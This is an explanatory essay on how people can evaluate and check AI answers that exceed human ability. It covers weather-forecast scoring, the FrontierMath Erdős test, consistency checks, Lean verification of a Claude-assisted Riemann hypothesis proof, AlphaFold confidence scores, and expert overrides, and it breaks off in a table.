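Endgame tables cover only positions with seven or fewer pieces, and most chess positions have far more. The tables also cannot rank the moves that keep a draw, although some are harder for a real opponent to answer. So two engines could both make no mistakes according to the tables while one wins many more games.

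In some other fields, testers can construct a problem from its answer. For example, they can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a program to recover them from the product. They can then check the program's answer even if no person could have solved the problem. But few important problems can be constructed this way. In medicine, nobody knows how to start with a treatment and construct a patient's case for which it would be the best one.

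### Scores against later events

Anyone can score a weather forecast once the weather arrives, even without a table of perfect forecasts or the skill to have made the forecast themselves. A common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If it rains, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 20% gets 0.64.

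AI weather models now often beat physics-based ones on average, but several studies found them worse at predicting extreme weather. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that much of this apparent weakness came from an unfair comparison.

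Most of the AI models in the earlier studies gave a single temperature, and their developers had trained them to minimise squared error. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible temperatures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the record for a city is 40°C, and a model has correctly learned that there is a 30% chance of 41°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 35°C. Its forecast will be 36.8°C, well below the record. The studies often compared such forecasts with a single run of a physics model, which simulates one possible course of the weather and so can reach 41°C.

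Looking only at days when a record high was set biases the comparison towards forecasters who tend to predict high temperatures. Someone who forecast a record every day would do very well on those days, and their false alarms on other days would never count.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared forecasts that all give many possible temperatures for each place. They tested two AI models against the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics model, which is run 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. The test covered temperatures over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics model's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were above all 50 of the physics model's runs, compared with 9–17% for one AI model and 11–21% for the other.

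Weather services usually correct a physics model's forecasts statistically before issuing them. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple correction of this kind, the physics model missed about as few records as the AI models did. But it then predicted records too often, and its Brier score was still worse than the AI models' scores.

Even here, the ranking depended on which temperatures were treated as correct. Most places have no thermometer, so forecasters use computer estimates of past temperatures. One standard estimate had 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022 and another had 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Under the second estimate, the physics model had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When the forecasts were compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, by 10% and 7% at three days. These results are good evidence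 against the claim that AI models are generally worse at record heat. But they cover only one year and don't include cyclones or extreme rain, and the European Centre has since improved its model's resolution.

Checking forecasts against later events works best when those events come soon and often. A weather model can be checked against thousands of results a day. A system that forecasts wars or the effects of a new tax might have only a few results to check in a decade, and by then it would no longer be in use.

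### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved math problem has no reference answer, but a computer can still check a proof of it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test made of such problems. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of questions, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues them. In August 2026, 652 were open, and Bloom selected the ones he thought most interesting and difficult, which gave the test 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof.

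A test of whether models can solve conjectures needs rules fixed in advance, because companies tend to announce the problems their models solve and not the ones on which they fail. In one test of 68 conjectures, each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

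Two successes are little evidence for ranking five models. If all five were equally good and each solution came from one of them at random, the same model would get both one time in five. But further attempts make luck a poor explanation here, since Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The test still can't rank the four models that scored zero, though one of them may be much closer to a solution than another.

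Spending more helped. Across all its attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total compared with about $20,000 for the main test, Astra solved five of the conjectures. It disproved one of them, which Erdős had been thinking about since 1931, during the main test. Astra had no published price at the time, so Epoch AI had used the price of a cheaper model, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. Epoch later excluded any solution that had cost more than $300 at the real price, including this disproof, which had cost $405.

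The score probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are different tasks. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the original could cite.

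The score is also hard to compare with human performance. A mathematician given 72 hours and $300 per problem would probably solve none, so 3% may already be superhuman under these conditions. But mathematicians don't normally work under such limits, and a problem can stay open because few people have tried it. Bloom tried to avoid neglected problems, though he calls his choice very personal. Seven of the problems also concern the same kind of set, so one new idea might solve several at once.

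Unsolved problems also run out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by humans and machines, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Once a model's training data include those proofs, only the remaining problems can test it fairly. The 17 solutions show that machines are much better at mathematics than the 3% suggests, but a direct comparison would require knowing how many attempts the solutions took and how much they cost.

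### Contradictions

People can see that two answers cannot both be right even when nobody can tell whether either one is. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds tests on this idea. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. More generally, each check specifies a relation *Q* that the correct answers must satisfy whenever the questions satisfy a relation *P*. If the model's answers violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong.

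Fluri and colleagues applied four such checks to Leela's evaluations of chess positions, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A full evaluation of each position should be almost the same before and after the change shown in the table.

| Change | Positions tested | Evaluation shifts by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
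| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that let White force mate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Stockfish also contradicted itself on every consistency test.

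The language models in the study did much worse on forecasts. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, 58.8% of its answers had strong violations. The models may have been worse than people at forecasting, but the method works either way because it doesn't require knowing the right forecast.

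To compare different kinds of contradiction, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure how much a gambler could win from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. The forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one on each party, that pay a dollar if that party wins. The gambler sells both for $1.20, pays out at most a dollar, and keeps at least 20 cents whatever happens. Their measure uses a more elaborate betting market. If a forecaster gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

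−2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

This is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. It is about 0.010 for 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums are off by 0.1. The second value is larger because an error near certainty matters more. For example, a forecaster who says 1% when the answer should be 11% is wrong by a factor of eleven.

Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, some of these checks, which involved conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with the Brier score, a measure of accuracy. Others gave little signal. This suggests that the better checks could roughly rank forecasters long before the events happen. But the correlation held among models that nobody had trained to pass the checks. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the forecasts did no better on other kinds and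 became no more accurate.

A system can therefore easily pass consistency checks without being accurate, whether by design or by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself on an event and its opposite, or on two wordings of the same question, but its answers reflect no knowledge of the events. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass and still be wrong, and they found that stronger engines were not necessarily more consistent. The method is most useful for finding specific mistakes in a system whose errors people could not otherwise detect.

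### Tests without human answers

Hector Zenil's group at King's College London has tried to measure AI without reference to human performance. Its test, SuperARC, uses compression and a type of probability to find the most likely explanation of data, according to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025). The group published its results in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

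A short description of data captures the pattern in it. For example, a hundred digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be described as "repeat 01 fifty times", and anyone who finds that description can predict the next digit. A random sequence usually has no description shorter than itself. Zenil sees science as this kind of compression, since a theory of planetary motion replaces long lists of observed positions. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he defines superintelligence as being flawless at abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable.

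The test has an advantage over one that experts mark, because a system gets no credit for repeating human mistakes. But no program can find the shortest description of every possible sequence, so testers have to rely on approximations, stick to short sequences, or generate the sequences from rules they know. If an approximation misses a pattern that a better system finds, the system's answer could again be marked wrong.

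It is also doubtful how well the scores measure useful ability. Zenil's group found that some newer language models did worse than older ones, which he takes as evidence that developers are optimising for human tests rather than deeper intelligence. Another explanation is that the test measures something that matters little for most tasks. Newer models had recently been solving old problems in mathematics, as the interview mentions. Zenil replies that these systems are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic tools, which he had long argued were necessary. That may be right, but a test of how well a system proves theorems should include the tools people use with it.

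Choosing compression is a human decision too. Zenil says his group left out social intelligence because it wanted to test skills useful in science. Because his standard is flawless performance, a system could far outperform every person in a narrow domain and still not meet it.

### Whether a weaker judge can rank stronger players

Chess also offers a test of whether people could rank systems that are better than they are. In 2006, the computer scientists Guid and Bratko used an engine called Crafty to compare fourteen world champions, most of whom were stronger players than the engine. Crafty looked 12 half-moves ahead in positions from world championship matches between 1886 and 2006, and the researchers recorded how much worse it rated each move played than its own top choice. Champions with a lower average difference ranked higher, and José Raúl Capablanca came first. *Computers choose*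 presented the results to chess fans.

Riis objected that this measured how much the champions played like Crafty. By the same method, Crafty would score best, and much stronger engines would score worse the less they resembled it. He gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty marked down, including a bishop move by Kasparov that Riis thought might be the only winning one. Crafty rated it more than two pawns worse than its own choice and did not rank it among its top twenty moves.

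In their reply, Bratko and Guid argued that a judge can make many mistakes and still put players in the right order. Their formula is like the one for yes/no tests, but with *n* possible mistakes instead of one, each equally likely. If the player finds the best move with probability *p* and the judge with probability *c*, independently of each other, they choose the same move with probability

*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/*n*

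With ten inferior moves and a judge who is right 70% of the time, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The scores are much too low, but they rank the players correctly. Rearranging the formula shows that the score rises with *p* whenever *c* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1), so with ten inferior moves the judge only has to do better than random guessing, which would be right about 9% of the time.

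As with yes/no tests, the ranking can be wrong when a player shares the judge's mistakes. Crafty would score 100% if it judged itself, not 49.9%. Researchers tested whether champions share enough of Crafty's mistakes to affect the ranking. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a stronger program or a deeper search was unlikely to change the order of players whose scores differed significantly. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, by Guid and Bratko, repeated the analysis with three stronger engines, and all of them ranked Capablanca ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz, at every search depth.

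But some of the closer comparisons changed. Crafty had put Karpov ahead of Kasparov at every depth, while Rybka 3, one of the strongest engines of the time, put Kasparov ahead. Bobby Fischer also did significantly better under Rybka. Riis had taken his examples of moves that Crafty misjudged from Fischer's and Kasparov's games, so his objection seems to have been right about those two players, though it didn't overturn the general ranking.

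Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta similarly thought, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, that only the players at the top and bottom of the ranking had secure places, because the order of the rest varied with search depth. They also noted that a quiet player is likely to score better on an engine-based measure than one who steers the game into difficult positions. Guid and Bratko agree that Capablanca's preference for simple positions helped him, so his first place doesn't show that he was the strongest champion. Regan and colleagues recommend using a panel of engines to reduce the influence of any one engine's biases.

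So a weaker judge can rank stronger players if the differences between them are large and their mistakes have little to do with the judge's. Both conditions are harder to meet among the strongest players. A perfect player agrees with a judge who is right 70% of the time in 70% of positions. A player who is wrong in only 1% of positions, but always makes the same mistake as the judge, agrees in 71% and so ranks higher. An overlap that small would not change the order of two players who are right 70% and 90% of the time.

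## Checking an answer that no human could have produced

A good overall record does not show that a particular answer is right. If a system is right 99 times in 100, its users usually can't tell which answer is the wrong one. To have better grounds for accepting an answer than the system's record, people have to check the answer itself, and how they can do that depends on the field.

In mathematics and parts of programming, a computer can check every step of an argument against fixed rules. This check, called formal verification, settles whether the conclusion follows. In much of science and engineering, people can run an experiment or wait for an outcome, which settles the matter for the case they tested, though with some delay and measurement error. In other fields, people often have to accept or reject an answer before either check is possible, so they can rely only on expert judgement.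 A lawyer choosing a trial strategy is usually in this position.

### When checking is easier than finding

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people can sometimes use answers from a system that is better than they are. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. As the story goes, finding those factors had taken him three years of Sundays, while his audience could check the multiplication in well under an hour.

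It is much harder to check that no better answer exists than to check that an answer works. Suppose a chess engine finds a forced mate in three moves. If the opponent never has more than 30 legal replies, there are at most 30 × 30 = 900 lines, and a patient beginner could check them all. But if the engine picks a quiet move as the best one available, checking that choice means comparing the move with every alternative, which is about as hard as choosing it.

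Whether a person or a computer can check an answer also depends on its form. Some proofs are easy for a computer to check but hopeless for a person, while others are readable but impossible for a computer to check as written. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 is an extreme case of the first kind.

### What Lean's kernel does

The proofs in the Erdős test are written in Lean. Microsoft developed the language in the early 2010s to check that software worked as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians later adopted it. Lean's kernel is a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from basic logical axioms.

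In Lean, a statement specifies what would count as a proof of it, and a proof is an object that meets the specification. For example, a number is even if it equals 2 times some whole number, so a proof that every multiple of 4 is even has to supply that whole number for each multiple. Given 4*k*, the proof supplies 2*k*, and the kernel checks that 4*k* = 2 × 2*k*. The kernel would reject a proof that supplied 3*k*, because 4*k* and 2 × 3*k* are not equal in general. Longer proofs combine many steps of this kind.

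Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof wherever it came from. A language model can guess, make mistakes and try thousands of dead ends without affecting the result, as long as the kernel rejects every invalid step. Using Lean to check an AI's proof isn't circular, since the kernel applies fixed rules literally instead of working statistically as a language model does.

For years it was difficult to get proofs into Lean at all. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that the mathematician Peter Scholze had finished a proof so convoluted that he wasn't sure it was right, and that he asked Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, whether people could type it in. Confirming the proof took about half a year. In 2025, formalising a one-page textbook proof still took days or weeks when all the concepts it used were already in the computer, the mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's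 *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Language models have since made this far quicker, and in the Riemann case the Lean code was the only proof that anyone had released.

### How the Riemann proof passed

The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½. This matters because the zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for a million can't be off by more than about 550, and there is a similar limit for every larger number.

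On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The work took about six weeks. He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. At an optimistic ten seconds a line, reading them would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. So checking this proof would be much harder for a human reader than finding it was for Alpöge and Claude.

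A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, took part in the checks, which used four criteria.

**The statement has to be correct.** A computer can confirm that a proof establishes some statement, but only people can judge whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement is that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The exception for 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one. Someone has to know this to see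 that the exception is harmless.

People can also test a statement by proving things from it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT used the proof to try to derive other statements that are mathematically equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Some equivalent statements are much simpler. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards,

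σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + e^*H* × ln *H*

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and *H* is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.3. An error in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would probably break the route from one statement to the other, and far more people can judge whether the simple one is written correctly.

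**The code has to compile.** Dozens of people ran all of it without errors and got the same exported proof. Compiling the whole library took 21 hours on a powerful rented computer. But compiling is weak evidence by itself. Someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and derive it in one line, and the code would still compile. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks people to confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Sutherland checked and found only the three standard axioms.

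**The theorem has to match the statement.** In 17 million lines, it would be easy to hide a second definition that has the same name but makes the theorem easier to prove. The human checkers had to write a short file that contained only the statement and depended on nothing but Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's library.

**Independent checkers have to accept the proof.** Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written other kernels. The developers' slides, Lean (2026), list kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Because different people wrote them in different languages, a mistake in one is unlikely to be in all the others. In Sutherland's tests, the kernel nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche accepted it in just over three. The kernel lean4lean reached its computing limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them once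 he raised it.

Separate kernels don't help if the logic they all implement is flawed. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, partly address this because they come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is sound, as nearly all modern mathematics does.

A malicious library could also attack the computer that checks it. Lean is a general-purpose language, so malicious code anywhere in a library "can spoil verification, destroy files, etc.", as *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns the users of a much smaller proof. The checkers avoided this by running on an exported copy of the proof that contained only data.

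Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, but it leaves out the first criterion. Even if every program worked perfectly, the claim would fail if Mathlib's statement did not match the Riemann hypothesis. Such a mismatch is very unlikely for a short statement that experts had studied before anyone proved it.

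The method works so well because the amount people have to judge grows with the length of the question, not the length of the answer. If Alpöge's proof had been a hundred times longer, the experts would still have had the same few lines to examine.

No one had to trust Alpöge or his employer, Anthropic. Anthropic had an obvious interest in good news, since it went public that same week. Alpöge also claimed at first that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted three days later that this was a joke. Either fact would have been a reason to doubt an ordinary announcement, but neither affected whether the kernel accepted the code.

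Alpöge's proof passed its check in a day, although people can't read it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a separate draft proof of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. People can read Masullo's proof, but nobody has confirmed it. He had shared it with other mathematicians months before the announcement, and they were still working through it.

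### Understanding the proof

Alpöge released the code without a paper and wrote that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Only one of the original files contained comments. Soon after the release, Buzzard said that mathematicians didn't even know why the theorem was true (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

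Alpöge described the general idea in his announcement, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, but Claude got the same effect by chaining together many transformations called theta lifts.

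Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. This is useful because the two constraints together can leave only one possibility. For example, the only whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 is 0. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's fuller account ran to 265 pages but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

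The code has also become much shorter. Volunteers found that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the original, while the rest built up background theory, much of which had never been in Lean's library. But automatic tools for deleting unused code removed at most about 8% of the lines, and the trimmed version never compiled, as ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reported.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic released a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it, and condensed it again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, and the result passed the same kinds of checks as the original. An ordinary computer can now build it in an hour or two.

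A formally verified proof is easier to revise safely than one a referee has approved. Rewriting a long human proof can introduce new mistakes, so someone has to referee the new version from the beginning. Sernau's team could replace whole sections and find out within hours whether the proof still held.

This does not mean that people understand the proof. When Sernau's team released the short version, no mathematician had read it through. Other projects have produced accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages in ordinary mathematical language. AI wrote much of both, and by the end of November nobody had independently reviewed either in full. No kernel checks the English text, so such an account could contain a mistake even though the Lean proof is correct.

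Extending the result also brings back some of the human work. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its code compiles but assumes three published theorems without proving them in Lean, so a person has to check that the assumptions match the theorems as published.

Mathematicians disagree about how much the lack of understanding matters. James Maynard, a winner of the Fields Medal, said that he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further. They argue roughly as follows:

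1. A proof is special because it gives people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word.
2. It can do this only if people can follow it and share its ideas with each other.
3. Nobody can follow the millions of lines of Lean.
4. So the Lean code doesn't do what mathematicians want from a proof.

The second premise seems too strong. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checkers, so they don't have to take Alpöge's word. They do have to trust the checkers and the hardware, but mathematicians already trust one another for long proofs outside their own fields. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge this, and reply that one person could in principle check a human proof alone. But working through 10,000 journal pages alone, as the classification of finite simple groups would require, is hardly more realistic than reading Alpöge's code.

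A formal check leaves out much of what mathematicians value. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, distinguished knowing that a proof exists from understanding it. Only understanding is likely to suggest new conjectures or new areas of mathematics. He thinks mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of the proof in under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

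How much this matters depends on what people want the theorem for. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results need only the truth of the hypothesis, so the checked code is enough to confirm them. The proof has so far been much less useful to anyone who hoped it would explain why primes behave as they do.

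The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute wrote its rules before the era of AI. The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute therefore cannot award the prize before late 2028, however many checkers accept the proof. The wait made sense for proofs that people had to read, because they often took a long time to find mistakes. For this proof, it mostly gives mathematicians time to understand the reasoning and debate who deserves credit.

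### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors.

Neal McBurnett, who says he didn't understand any of the proofs, downloaded all the formal ones and checked that they were internally consistent. But for the rest, someone has to find a specialist in each subject to read the argument. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematicians "scrambling" to assess the results, some of which are so long or opaque that specialists have to do substantial work to check them.

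Suppose a company releases 200 manuscripts in a day without formal proofs, and a specialist needs two weeks to referee each one. Checking them all would take one person 400 weeks, or about eight years. A specialist who finds a mistake on page 40 may also get a corrected manuscript the next morning and have to start again. Checking the manuscripts may still be easier than finding the proofs would have been, but it depends on the few people who are able to do it.

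Even with a Lean proof, a person has to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should. This takes more work for obscure results than it did for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis before the proof, and many experts had read it. A new result about an unusual object may need new definitions, which the model might also have written. If one of them is subtly wrong, the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so somebody has to read the definitions in all 722 manuscripts.

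In September, OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite values from a smooth start. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it carries a million-dollar Clay prize. Mathematicians were more sceptical of this claim, partly because some said that OpenAI had relied more on researchers' earlier work than it admitted. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reported that by December there was still less confidence in this proof than in the Riemann proof. Without a check that everyone accepts, it is hard to judge whether a proof is correct separately from who deserves credit for it, even though a dispute over credit is not evidence that the proof is wrong.

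### AlphaFold's confidence scores

Biology has no equivalent of a kernel. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and nobody can work out the shape by hand from the sequence alone. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, can often predict the shape very accurately. Researchers can check a prediction by measuring the protein, for example by growing crystals of it and recording how they scatter X-rays, but this can take months and sometimes fails.

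Until a protein's structure has been measured, researchers have AlphaFold's own confidence score, called pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. It is AlphaFold's estimate of how well its prediction would agree with a measured structure on a scale called lDDT, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. To calculate lDDT for an amino acid, a researcher takes its measured distances to others within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and finds the share that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The lDDT score is the average of the four shares, so shares of 60%, 84%, 96% and 100% give a score of 85.

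Since the scale uses only nearby distances, it can miss large errors. If a protein has two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, AlphaFold could predict the shape of each part almost perfectly, and so deserve high scores throughout, while placing the parts at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold gives a separate estimate for such errors, but people who look only at pLDDT will not see that estimate.

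*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions with 102 maps from X-ray experiments. Predictions typically differed from the published experimental structures by about 1 ångström. Two measurements of the same protein in different crystals typically differed by about 0.6 ångströms, so part of the gap may have come from real variation in shape. But about 10% of the positions AlphaFold had predicted with very high confidence were wrong by more than 2 ångströms, which is longer than a typical carbon-carbon bond.

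An error of that size often doesn't matter to someone who wants to know a protein's rough shape, but it can matter a great deal to someone designing a drug to fit a pocket in its surface. The designer can infer from the score that the predicted pocket is probably right, but only an experiment can show whether it is.

One cause of the errors was that the version of AlphaFold in that study ignored other molecules that bind to a protein and change its shape. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, can include many of them. But in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) later found misleading confidence scores for proteins that can switch between two quite different shapes. Among the many structures that AlphaFold generated, the scores tended to favour those that did not match the measured alternative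 shape. AlphaFold captured the switch in only one of seven such proteins that were probably not in the training data.

A confidence score helps researchers decide which predictions to test first, but it comes from the same system as the prediction and can be wrong for the same reasons. An experiment avoids this problem, but it covers much less than a formal proof because we learn very little about one protein by measuring another. AlphaFold's public database has over 200 million predicted structures, and nobody will ever measure most of them.

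### A treatment plan that doctors think is wrong

Sometimes neither a proof nor an experiment is available in time, as with the medicine that doctors refuse to give in Manheim's example. Suppose doctors must start treatment tonight for a patient with a severe infection, kidney disease and a rare immune disorder. The standard treatment is drug A, and about 20% of similar patients die on it. A system with an excellent record recommends drug B and predicts a 15% chance of death. The doctors think B is dangerous with this immune disorder and put the chance of death at 30%.

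A formal check can cover only parts of the plan. A program can confirm that the dose follows from the patient's weight and kidney function, just as Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its axioms. The program can't confirm that B is safe with this disorder, because that depends on the patient's body and can't be derived from stated rules.

The doctors can also check some of the system's reasons. They might confirm that the bacteria are sensitive to B, that the studies the system cites exist, and that the patient isn't taking anything that reacts with B. This is worth doing, since one false reason could be enough to reject the plan. But suppose seven of the system's eight reasons hold up, and the eighth is that an unusual pattern in the patient's blood tests makes B safe. If the doctors have never seen the pattern and no study describes it, the seven successful checks tell them little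 about the only point on which they and the system disagree.

The doctors would not learn much by giving B and watching the outcome either. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system is right about B. A patient given B has an 85% chance of surviving if the system is right and a 70% chance if the doctors are. If the patient survives, the doctors should raise their 10% to only about 12%. They will also never see what would have happened to the same patient on A.

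Even if the doctors approved a clinical trial, it would need about 900 patients on each drug to distinguish a rate of 15% from a rate of 20% by the usual statistical standard. The country may not have that many patients with a rare combination of diseases. The trial would also measure the drug's average effect across the group, whereas the system's advice depended on something unusual about this patient.

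Doctors can test some recommended treatments with an experiment on one patient. If a system recommended an unusual drug for high blood pressure, they could alternate it with the standard drug every few weeks and compare the readings. This works when the effects are quick and reversible and a bad week does no lasting harm, none of which is true of a severe infection.

The doctors could ask a specialist in the immune disorder, who might recognise the pattern in the blood tests once the system has flagged it. If she does, her judgement is evidence for the plan. If she doesn't, the doctors still can't tell whether the system has made a mistake or found something no specialist knows about, and they have to choose a drug anyway.

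## Human review and the value of an expert's override

An override is a human decision to replace the system's answer with a different one. When an expert and the system disagree and nobody can check either answer in time, someone has to choose between them. How often an override is right depends mainly on how accurate the expert and the system are, and it takes only a short calculation to work out for yes/no questions.

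Let *h* be the share of cases that the human gets right and *a* the share that the system gets right, and suppose their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The system alone is wrong in a share *h*(1 − *a*) of all cases, and the human alone is wrong in a share *a*(1 − *h*). The share of disagreements in which the system is wrong is therefore

*h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

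For an expert who is right 90% of the time, 10,000 cases would give these results:

| System's accuracy | Disagreements | System wrong | Expert wrong | System wrong in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
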